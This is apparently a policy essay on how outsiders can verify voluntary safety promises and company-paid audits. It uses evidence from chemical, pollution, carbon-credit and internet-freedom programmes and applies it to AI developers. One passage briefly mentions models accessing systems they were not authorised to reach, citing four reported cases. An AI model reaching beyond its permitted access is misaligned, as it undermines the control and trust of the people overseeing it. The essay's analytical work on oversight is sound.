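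The improvements were mostly in the flow of information. The committees did not speed up the expensive building repairs, and workers did not report that the committees had gained more authority over safety policy. Nobody died in an accident at any of the factories during the study, so the experiment can't show whether a working committee prevents disasters.

Boudreau also found that the Alliance overestimated its own success. Of the 36 factories that had taken part in the enforcement programme by the second visit, 13 had committees that had never done a risk assessment, though the Alliance's records showed that all 13 had. In a couple of cases the factory had falsified the record, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. The Alliance had access to the factories and could cut off their orders, but it was still wrong about more than a third of them, and a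 second set of visitors had to discover the errors.

### Would the same methods work on a secret AI committee?

The factories sent their evidence to the Alliance, not to the public, so a committee can become more active without publishing its minutes. But someone with power over the company has to see them. A garment factory that defied the Alliance stood to lose 29 buyers at once. No group of customers has comparable power over a frontier developer. A government that buys a company's models might come closest, but the White House accord gives nobody the right to penalise a signatory whose committee does nothing.

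The lesson about scope applies almost unchanged to AI companies. When a signatory announces that an external auditor has assessed its controls, outsiders will need to know what the auditor agreed to leave out. An audit might cover public releases but not the models staff use internally, much as TÜV Rheinland's covered one floor but not the pillars. Outsiders will also need to know when the audit took place and which version of the model the auditor saw. A company could publish all of this without revealing how its models work.

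The statistical methods are much harder to apply to AI companies. Short and colleagues could detect a 4 per cent difference in recorded violations because they had nearly 17,000 audits, and Boudreau could assign enforcement at random because there were 84 factories. Only six companies signed the White House accord, so if one of their committees improves after an outsider starts checking it, there will be no comparison group to show whether it would have improved anyway.

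Factories also resemble one another, and their deadly hazards are well known. Of the 26 items on Boudreau's checklist, 23 appear in an ILO code of practice for the industry. A locked door trapped garment workers in the Triangle factory fire in New York in 1911, and any visitor can check whether a door is locked. Even boilers, which the Bangladesh Accord left out, were a known hazard at the time. Someone inspecting a frontier AI developer has no checklist based on a century of accidents. The worst failure of an AI system may be one that nobody has seen before, so a committee could complete every required assessment without looking for it.

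Secrecy would also make a governance body harder to verify. Most workers in the experiment knew that their factory had a safety committee, and the researchers could interview its members. Through these interviews, they found that one factory had presented workers as members of a committee that was actually made up of managers. An inspector at an AI company could run the same check only if the company disclosed the members' names, in confidence if necessary, and let them answer freely.

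## Did sustainability pledges and labels match what companies did?

Companies also make voluntary promises about pollution, many of which are easier to check than promises about working conditions. Since 1987, larger American manufacturers have had to report their toxic chemical releases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year. Researchers can use these mandatory reports to compare companies that made a promise with companies that didn't.

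### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14 per cent of the American public viewed the chemical industry favourably, down from 30 per cent a decade earlier. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to take part.

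The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, which set out what companies had to organise but not how much pollution they had to cut. For instance, a company had to reduce waste, but it set its own target and could comply by using less office paper. Each year, each company's chief executive signed a self-assessment and sent it to the association. One of the association's board members called the programme's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

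King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked, using data on about 1,500 companies with 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity, so one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what each plant would normally release for its size and branch of the industry, and scored it by how far its actual releases were above or below that figure.

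Companies that joined tended to pollute more than similar companies that stayed out. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, this difference in pace was no longer statistically significant, but neither analysis showed members improving faster. Toxic emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the same period. A typical member could therefore have truthfully announced a large cut in pollution since joining, although the programme may have contributed nothing to it.

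King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen". If companies respond to public pressure in their own ways, outsiders can learn from the differences. Once they all adopt the same code, the careless ones are harder to pick out, and each can cite the code after an accident.

A defender of the programme could object that dirty companies may have joined because they found pollution hard to cut and wanted help, and so would have improved slowly with or without Responsible Care. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addressed this by looking for plants that were in the programme for reasons unrelated to their own pollution. Their working paper gives the example of Dow Chemical. If regulators in New Jersey force Dow to clean up a plant there, joining becomes cheaper for Dow as a whole, and its Louisiana plant joins too, although nothing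 has changed in Louisiana. The method assumes that Dow doesn't apply what it learns in New Jersey to its Louisiana plant.

On this estimate, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at the plants in the study was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of that decline.

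### Fewer accidents, perhaps

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a more favourable result on safety. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they counted 304 accidents between 1988 and 2001 that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had more of these accidents, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12 at other plants. But after adjusting for the kind of company that joined, the researchers estimated that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a 69 per cent reduction.

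They attribute the difference between accidents and pollution to cost. Managers can prevent many accidents by being more attentive, which saves the company money on liability and insurance. Cutting pollution usually takes new equipment, and where the law doesn't limit a chemical, the company may get nothing back.

The explanation is plausible, but the estimate is uncertain. It is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a lenient standard. It also implies that, without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, almost four times the actual rate at other plants. A simpler method, matching members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, gave a reduction of only 0.66. If the effect is real, a voluntary AI safety programme might help most with problems that already cost the developer money, such as the theft of its models, and least with harms to other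 people.

### What changed when outside auditors arrived

In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from members' plants and other plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014) made a similar comparison of accidents at 1,460 facilities and found no significant effect.

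The audit criteria may explain this. To be certified, a company needed a system for setting and reviewing goals and had to show progress, but the programme set no limit on emissions, according to an earlier draft by Vidovic and colleagues. Certification also had less to add over time, because laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988.

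Andrew King is more positive in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which cites a federal report crediting King and Lenox's research with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. The research may well have helped bring in the auditors. But an AI company that hires an external auditor by the White House accord's deadline will have taken a step that had no measurable effect on either outcome in the chemical industry.

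### ISO 14001

The association modelled its certificate on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. A certified organisation must have procedures for setting environmental goals and checking its progress, and an outside auditor confirms that it has them. Like Responsible Care, the standard sets no limit on pollution. More than 670,000 organisations hold ISO 14001 certificates, according to CSQA's *The new ISO 14001:2026 has been published*. The American standards institute ANSI dates the new edition to 15 April 2026, so the studies below all concern earlier editions.

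Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers allowed for past emissions, past compliance and some facilities' tendency to seek certification. Their companion study (2005) found that certified facilities also complied better with the law than they would have without the certificate.

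*Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found no significant overall difference in environmental performance between certified and uncertified facilities. Only the certified facilities that had implemented the standard well performed better than uncertified ones.

These results can be reconciled if some certified facilities take the standard seriously and others don't, because a study's average would then depend on how many of each it includes. Erauskin-Tolosa, Zubeltzu-Jaka and colleagues (2020), in *ISO 14001, EMAS and environmental performance*, pooled 53 studies of ISO 14001 and a similar European scheme and found a positive effect on average, which was stronger where companies had held the certificate for longer. But cleaner companies may be more willing to seek certification, and pooling can't remove a bias that many of the studies share.

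On balance, ISO 14001 probably does some good, but a customer who sees only the certificate can't tell a facility that follows the standard from one that only keeps the paperwork. The evidence on confidential audits is more encouraging. Vidovic and colleagues note that certified facilities cut pollution more in the more systematic studies, which led those researchers to suggest that audits might improve compliance even when nobody publishes the results.

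### Forest carbon credits

A carbon credit is supposed to represent one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has removed from the atmosphere or kept out of it. Companies buy credits to offset their own emissions. A forest conservation project predicts how much forest would disappear without the project, called the baseline, and earns credits for the difference between the baseline and the actual loss.

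Suppose a developer predicts that a forest will lose 1,000 hectares without a project, and it loses only 400 with the project. The project earns credits for saving 600 hectares. If the forest would have lost only 450 hectares without the project, then the project saved 50, and about 8 per cent of the credits are genuine. Satellites can measure the 400 hectares lost, but nobody can observe the baseline, which is the loss that would have happened without the project.

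West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation*, tested the baselines of 26 projects in six countries. They compared each project with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of places without a project whose combined deforestation had closely followed the project area's in earlier years. They used later deforestation in those places to estimate how much the project area would have had without the project. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. For the 18 projects with enough public information, only about 6 per cent of the expected credits matched real reductions.

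Verra, which runs the main standard for such projects, objected that these comparisons missed local conditions. This is a reasonable concern, since a new road can threaten one forest but not another that had matched it for years. But bad luck in matching could explain a gap this wide only if many of the matches were off in the same direction.

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined evidence on 2,346 projects of several kinds, which had issued credits for almost a billion tonnes of emissions. It estimated that less than 16 per cent of those credits represented real reductions.

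| Type of project | Credits matched by real reductions |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial greenhouse gas | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial greenhouse gas | 16% |
| Supplying cleaner cooking stoves | 11% |
| Wind power | No significant reduction |
| Improved forest management | No significant reduction |

The deforestation figure is higher than 6 per cent because it is based on several studies. The two papers are not fully independent, since West worked on both.

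Outside auditors had checked these projects before they could issue credits. Much of the problem was in the approved methods, which let developers choose a generous baseline. A project could therefore follow the rules and still sell credits for protecting forest that nobody was going to cut down. Organisational researchers describe this as a gap between practice and outcome.

When an AI company says its safety committee prevented harm, it relies on the same kind of unobservable baseline, which is what would have happened without the committee. A release plan dated before the committee's review would set that baseline in advance.

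### True figures that mislead

A company can also mislead people through selective disclosure, without exaggerating anything. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) measured this across 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries. They calculated the share of its relevant environmental impacts that each company disclosed, then compared it with the same share weighted by the damage each impact does.

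A hypothetical manufacturer has five kinds of impact. Business travel and office electricity each do $1 million of damage a year, water use does $3 million, waste does $5 million, and its furnaces do $90 million. It publishes accurate figures for everything except the furnaces. It has therefore disclosed 80 per cent of its impacts (four out of five) but only 10 per cent of the damage. The 70-percentage-point gap measures how selective its disclosure is.

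The most damaging companies were less selective than others in what they disclosed, especially in countries where they faced more scrutiny. This is mildly encouraging for AI, since frontier developers get plenty of attention. But Marquis and colleagues could calculate the gap only because they had an independent estimate of each company's impacts, including undisclosed ones. To check an AI company's safety results for similar selectivity, a reader would need at least a list of every test the company ran. The company could publish that list without publishing the tests, perhaps describing the most sensitive entries in general terms.

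The choice of measure also matters. The American Chemistry Council reports that Responsible Care companies have cut their nitrogen oxide emissions per unit of output, known as emissions intensity, by 15 per cent. If output had grown by 20 per cent over the same period, total emissions would have risen by 2 per cent. Intensity is a fair measure of how cleanly a plant runs, but the exposure of people downwind depends on total emissions.

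Punishing selective disclosure can lead some companies to disclose less. In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) modelled a company that knows how several of its activities have turned out and an activist group that may audit it and punish it for hiding the bad ones. In their model, a company with a poor reputation has little to lose from admitting a failure, so it tends to disclose everything. A company with a good reputation gains little by announcing a success and often says nothing. Companies in between are the most likely to publish successes and hide failures. If the penalty for this rises, some of them will disclose everything, but others will disclose nothing. A campaign against misleading AI safety reports could likewise result in fewer reports, unless companies are also required to publish them.

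### Companies behaved better when regulators were watching

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied whether American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act kept commitments to find and report their own violations between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, and also if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law, where self-regulation was most needed, were significantly less likely to follow through.

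Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement. The finding about threats complicates this a little, because a company that makes a promise under threat from a regulator may not keep it. Regular inspections seem to help companies keep promises they made more freely. The White House accord was not a response to any formal penalty, but it also came without inspections.

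The American nuclear industry shows how a private body can draw on a regulator's power. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety organisation, which one detailed study judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice revealed its assessment of a member to the federal nuclear regulator, which then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Nuclear operators also faced less competition than chemical companies, so the regulator's involvement may not fully explain the institute's success.

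### New rules for claims and for standards bodies

Since 27 September 2026, European Union countries have had to apply Directive 2024/825, which restricts environmental claims to consumers. A company may not call a product "green" or "eco-friendly" unless it can demonstrate excellent environmental performance. Sustainability labels must come from a public authority or rest on a certification scheme with independent monitoring. Companies may no longer advertise a product as climate neutral because they bought carbon credits. A promise about future environmental performance needs a detailed public plan with measurable targets and dates, and an independent expert must check progress regularly and make the findings available to consumers. (The European Commission had also proposed a separate law under which independent verifiers would check environmental claims before companies used them, but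 negotiations stalled in June 2025.)

The directive doesn't cover claims about AI safety, but its rule on future promises is a useful comparison. Both that rule and the White House accord call for an auditor, but the accord lets the signatories keep the findings private. The directive's rule on labels seems weaker, given that mandatory certification had no detectable effect in Responsible Care. The ban on claims based on offsets avoids that problem because it applies whether or not a company has a certificate.

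Oxford Net Zero's *Governing climate credibility* (2026) points out that debates about climate standards usually concern their impact or technical content, and far less often how the bodies that write them are run. ECOS's *Keeping science in the SBTi Corporate Net Zero Standard* warns that one of these bodies, the Science Based Targets initiative, might retreat from stricter rules on clean energy. Companies could then claim that clean energy investments elsewhere fully covered their gas-powered data centres.

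ECOS, a European environmental coalition, signed an open letter called *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*. More than 40 organisations and experts had backed the letter by 26 October 2026, according to *WRI welcomes new principles for good governance in corporate standards* (Wright, 2026). Under the letter's ten principles, standards bodies should publish their funding and their members' interests, and explain how they weighed the comments they received. Companies that a standard governs should not help choose the people who represent everyone else. The principles also say that auditors should be restricted in selling other services to the companies they assess, and should hear from workers and affected communities as well as management.

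An AI safety body that followed these principles would have to publish a register of its members' interests, so it could not keep them anonymous, but it could still meet in private. The principles mostly cover fair procedure, and a fairly run body can still adopt a poor method, as the carbon credits show.

### Catastrophes are too rare to count

Pollution and deforestation happen all the time and leave records, so researchers could compare promises with results a few years later. King and Lenox chose not to judge companies by their accidents because accidents are too rare to provide much information. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran did use accidents, but even with 304 of them, their result was barely significant.

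The worst outcomes that AI safety bodies exist to prevent have never happened, and a company's clean record is weak evidence that it is safe. Suppose a careful company has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 5 per cent chance. An outsider who initially thinks a company is equally likely to be either should be only 53 per cent confident that it is careful after three years without a catastrophe, and 60 per cent confident after ten. Over those ten years, a careless company would have had a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

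Outsiders could learn faster from smaller failures, such as models accessing systems they were not supposed to reach, but they would need a reasonably complete count. A company that looks harder for such incidents will also report more of them. King and Lenox had a similar problem, since members of Responsible Care may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more accurately. Still, their study covered one of the most measured industries, in a country with elaborate public reporting rules, and they thought such a study would be almost impossible in many others. The public has no comparable register of near misses at frontier developers, and knows about Anthropic's four cases of unauthorised access because Anthropic reported them.

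## When can an auditor paid by the company be trusted?

An outsider who can't observe a company's safety committee or count its accidents may have to rely on someone who has inspected the company. Under the White House accord, each signatory is supposed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, so the companies will choose and pay their own auditors.

### What an attestation contains

A third-party attestation is an outside reviewer's statement that it has checked a specified claim against specified evidence. Suppose a company claims that its safety committee reviewed every model before release in 2026. The reviewer needs criteria for judging this claim, such as whether a minor update counts as a model and whether a committee that only received an email counts as having reviewed it. The evidence might include minutes, dated release records and interviews with members. The reviewer must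 be independent of the company, and the statement must give an assurance level, which indicates how much checking the reviewer did.

Accountants use two main levels. Reasonable assurance is the higher one and is normal for a listed company's annual accounts. The reviewer tests the records thoroughly enough to state a positive opinion:

- "In our opinion, the committee reviewed every model before release in 2026, in all material respects."

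For limited assurance, the reviewer does less, often mainly asking questions and looking for anything odd in the documents. The conclusion is a double negative:

- "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the committee did not review every model before release in 2026."

These sentences mean different things, though a hurried reader could easily miss the difference. Suppose the company released twelve models and the committee skipped two. A reviewer who checked the files on three models, chosen at random, would have a 55 per cent chance of missing both gaps, and could then honestly write the second sentence. A reviewer who checked nine would have only a 5 per cent chance. Accounting standards don't define the two levels by sample size, and with only twelve models a reviewer might as well check them all. The reviewer should also take the list of models from the company's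 release records, because a model that the committee skipped won't appear in its minutes.

An announcement that an auditor has "reviewed our safety governance" could refer to any of three claims, which need very different evidence.

| Claim | Criteria | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee exists | The decision that set it up | Appointment letters, interviews with members | It may never meet |
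| It followed its charter | The charter | Minutes, release records, the papers members received | It may have approved a dangerous model after a proper review |
| Its decisions were sound | An agreed standard of acceptable risk | The technical evidence behind each decision, preferably with new tests | The standard or the tests may be poor |

In late 2015 an auditor could truthfully have attested that DeepMind's ethics board existed, since it had met that August. Checking whether a committee followed its charter is more useful and fairly routine, if the charter is specific enough. Attesting that its decisions were sound is much harder, because experts disagree about how to measure the worst risks from AI and how much risk is acceptable. An auditor could more realistically check whether the committee saw all the relevant test results and whether its stated reasons matched them.

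### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

All of this assumes that the auditor reports what it finds. The best evidence on whether company-paid auditors do so comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the High Court introduced compulsory environmental audits in 1996. Factories with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who measured their air and water pollution during three visits a year. The auditor reported to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

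The system's rules included sensible safeguards. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. So many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

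Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 factories they identified as eligible for these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 for the new system and left 240 under the old one for two years, 2009 and 2010. The new system differed in four ways:

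1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

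Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories audited under the old system, without having told the auditors that they might. The researchers could therefore compare what the auditors reported with the pollution the factories actually released.

Under the old system, the auditors' readings had little to do with the repeat readings. For particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories were over the legal limit, while the repeat readings put the figure at 59 per cent. Auditors placed 73 per cent of factories between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but only 19 per cent were actually in that range. A reading just under the limit was convenient to invent because it kept the factory out of trouble without looking suspiciously low.

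The next table covers all the pollutants, using the study's estimates.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the repeat readings | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference, or false passes | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

False passes fell by about 80 per cent. Under the old system, a reading had a 56 per cent chance of being within the limit, and learning that the auditor had passed it should have raised that estimate to 66 per cent at most (55.7 divided by 84.5). Under the new system, a pass could raise the estimate from about 61 per cent to as much as 92 per cent.

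In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show a pass at factories under the new system, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors moving to that system. Firms that had been filing false reports were evidently able to measure pollution when they had a reason to. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors placed 39 per cent of factories just under the particulate limit, compared with 14 per cent in the repeat readings.

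### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine, including the factories' long records of violations.

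Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because accurate audits changed a factory's behaviour when it risked a severe penalty, and the regulator seldom threatened or imposed one for small violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities less than 10 per cent of the time when a factory exceeded a limit by less than half, and over 70 per cent of the time when a factory exceeded it more than tenfold.

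The reforms were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much any one of them achieved. There were too few factories to test each part separately, and the parts probably depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, those known to be lenient would stay in demand despite the repeat readings. An auditor who was paid more but never checked could take the higher fee without reporting more accurately. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later, and the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped at exactly that point. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus, so this is only suggestive. Changing only who pays may not do much, since it made only a small difference in the large study of factory audits described earlier.

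The experiment lasted only two years, and the people repeating the readings might eventually have colluded with auditors too. It also concerned something instruments can measure, whereas nobody can measure a committee's discussion again ten days later. But a second reviewer could read the same minutes and test results as the first and see whether they support the same conclusion.

### When the public can't read the report

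In Gujarat, the regulator at least received the auditors' reports. An AI company may want its auditor's report to stay confidential. Technology companies have used such an arrangement for nearly two decades through the Global Network Initiative (GNI).

GNI began in 2008, with companies, human rights groups, academics and investors as members. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group and founding member, recalled that trust between internet companies and human rights groups had reached a low point in 2006 (EFF, 2013). Yahoo had given the Chinese government data about a journalist, Shi Tao, who went to prison, and Google was censoring its Chinese search engine. Companies that join GNI promise to protect users' privacy and freedom of expression when governments demand data or want content removed. Every two or three years, an outside assessor examines how well each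 company keeps this promise.

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) documents its assessment procedure unusually well in the *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024). The company picks a GNI-accredited assessor, then negotiates and pays the fee. The assessor examines the company's policies and usually eight case studies of how it handled particular demands or risks. Human rights groups and other outside members can suggest cases, but the company and the assessor agree on the final list. The report must name any suggested case they leave out and explain why.

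The company may write the first draft of most of the report, which the assessor then checks. The company also gets two chances to correct errors and remove confidential material before the Global Network Initiative sees the report. The assessor must state whether it had enough access to do the job.

A group of GNI members then reads the report on a secure website, where they can't download or print it, and questions the company and the assessor. The assessor can't reveal non-public information that isn't in the report. The group votes on whether the company is trying in good faith to put GNI's principles into practice and is getting better at it. In the toolkit's sample ballot, companies have six of the twelve votes, human rights groups three, academics two and investors one. A favourable finding needs eight votes, including at least half of those in each category, and the company under assessment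 can't vote. GNI's board makes the final decision. It can require the company to fix problems, place it under special review or, in the end, expel it.

The assessor sees more than the reviewers at the Global Network Initiative (GNI) do, and the reviewers see far more than the public. The public gets the board's one-sentence finding on each company, general lessons, and mostly anonymous cases. GNI's public report on the 2021/22 assessments of eleven companies, *The GNI Principles at Work* (2023), still has about 80 pages before its annex of case studies, but a company can exclude any non-public information it shared with the board. Each company also publishes its own account of the outcome, in whatever form it likes.

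Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were all found compliant in the first round, according to Access Now's *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments*. All five companies were found compliant in the second, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Global Network Initiative Releases Public Report on the 2015/16 Independent Assessments*. GNI explained at the time that "compliant" meant making good-faith efforts and improving. It now tells companies to avoid words like "compliance" and "pass" when announcing their results, which is sensible, since a company can make an honest effort and still handle many demands badly. Fifteen companies were due for assessment in the latest cycle, and GNI released its 2025 annual report on 4 November 2026, according to *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (Anjum, 2026).

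### Why the Electronic Frontier Foundation left

EFF resigned on 10 October 2013, after leaked documents revealed the extent of surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The companies had received secret government orders that they could not discuss, even in GNI's confidential meetings. EFF would no longer sign joint statements that relied on what companies told other members about their security. It also doubted that audits, "no matter how independent", would uncover weaknesses that governments had secretly created in companies' products.

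EFF objected that the law kept essential evidence from everyone involved. It did not accuse the assessors of dishonesty, and it credited GNI with making companies more aware of censorship and surveillance. None of the Gujarat reforms would have supplied the missing evidence, because an assessor chosen at random and paid from a common fund would have known no more about the secret orders than one the company had picked.

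The Global Network Initiative (GNI) agreed with EFF about the secrecy of the orders. In July 2013, it joined companies and campaigners in a letter demanding that the US government be more open about surveillance (Global Network Initiative, 2013). GNI defends its own confidentiality in its *Assessment FAQ*, saying that companies share more when they know the information won't be published, and that members can then discuss sensitive cases in detail. It also acknowledges that it can't determine whether a company with billions of users handled each of its thousands of government requests properly.

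A good reason for confidentiality is that publishing the details of how a company quietly resisted a government's demand could endanger its staff in that country. But confidentiality only helps with information that a company is legally free to share with an assessor and would prefer not to publish. Where the law forbids sharing, the honest course is to narrow the claim, for example by stating that the finding does not cover secret national security orders. The toolkit partly does this by requiring assessors to report when missing information materially affected their work, but a company may be unable to tell the assessor that anything is missing. AI companies could face the same problem if an auditor without security clearance needs to know how their models did on the government's classified cyber benchmarks.

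### Five conditions for relying on an auditor

Five questions help an outsider decide how much weight to give an auditor's statement. The table applies them to both Gujarat systems and to GNI.

| Question | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | GNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | The factory | Researchers, at random | The company, from an accredited pool |
| Who pays? | The factory | A central fund, at a fixed rate | The company, at a negotiated rate |
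| Who re-checks the work? | Hardly anyone | Independent engineers, for 20% of readings | Members question the report, but no second assessor repeats the work |
| Who may read the full report? | The factory and the regulator | The factory and the regulator | The company, GNI's reviewers and its board, after redactions |
| What does the auditor lose by being wrong? | Its certificate, in theory | Pay, and probably future work | Its contract with GNI, after a serious breach |

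GNI's assessors are selected and paid much as auditors were under Gujarat's old system. That doesn't mean they file false reports. GNI trains them, bars them for a year from taking a job with the company they assessed, and lets members challenge their independence. The reviewing group also includes human rights groups that may know the cases well. But Gujarat's old system had strict rules for auditors too, and nobody knew how badly those rules were working until someone repeated the measurements.

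Auditor selection would need some adapting for AI companies. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to learn a client's business, as financial auditors do. An auditor of a frontier developer would also need time to learn how the company trains and tests its models, so an outside body might assign one for three years at a fixed fee. There may be too few qualified auditors for random assignment to make much difference. Even so, it would help if the company could not dismiss its auditor after a bad report.

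If the conditions can't all be met, re-checking is probably the one to insist on, because without it nobody can tell how well the others are working. To protect confidential information, a second reviewer could sign the same confidentiality agreement, repeat a random fifth of the first reviewer's checks, and publish only how often the two disagreed.

Who may read the report matters mainly because readers differ in what they can do about it. The Gujarat experiment did not need public audit reports because the regulator could shut a factory down. GNI's board can at most expel a company, which loses its membership but no customers or licences. If an AI auditor's report goes only to the company's own board, the board can act on it but has reasons not to. Restricting readers also weakens the last condition, because an auditor has little to fear from being wrong if nobody outside the company can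 compare the report with what happened.

When a company selects and pays its auditor and nobody re-checks the work, outsiders should give a favourable report little weight, but they can take an unfavourable one much more seriously. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors had strong incentives to report false passes and almost none to report false failures.

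## What can outsiders check about AI companies today?

Hardly anyone outside an AI company will see an auditor's report on it, so most people have to rely on what the company publishes. Two groups of researchers have produced scores from that material. Government testers can check more because they run the models themselves. A few reviewers have also examined how the companies work from inside them.

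### Scoring the 2023 promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the Biden White House's commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point if its public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

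OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent and Apple last with 13.3 per cent. The average is 54 per cent in the published abstract, 52 and 53 per cent in earlier drafts, and 52.5 per cent when calculated from the individual scores in the paper, but the difference matters little.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The average for this commitment was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three available points each. (The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9 per cent, but this can't be right. With 11 zeros and no full marks, the average could not exceed 20.8 per cent.)

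### What does a zero mean?

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. As Wang and colleagues point out, only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information. Nvidia could guard its weights closely without saying so, since describing its defences might help a thief. Some other companies mostly don't develop models and had little to protect.

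The researchers reply that at least one company had published evidence for each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably disclose something too. This is a fair criticism of the companies' openness, but it gives readers little information about how secure the companies are.

A zero should lower an outsider's opinion of a company more if secure companies usually publish evidence of their security. Suppose that half of all companies protect their weights properly, and that the rest never publish evidence of good protection. If 40 per cent of the secure companies publish, a company that publishes nothing has a 37.5 per cent chance of being secure. If 90 per cent of them publish, that chance falls to about 9 per cent. Outsiders don't know which publication rate is closer to the truth.

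A point can also be misleading. Companies averaged 92.2 per cent on marking AI-generated sound and images, but many earned those points because they make no models that produce either. All 16 got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government consortium, whether or not they shared anything there. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

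One indicator comes close to measuring whether a safety body has any power. To meet it, a company had to identify a trust and safety team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and the start-up Inflection met it. OpenAI had the highest total score but had not publicly shown, by the study's standard, that its team had either the resources or the authority.

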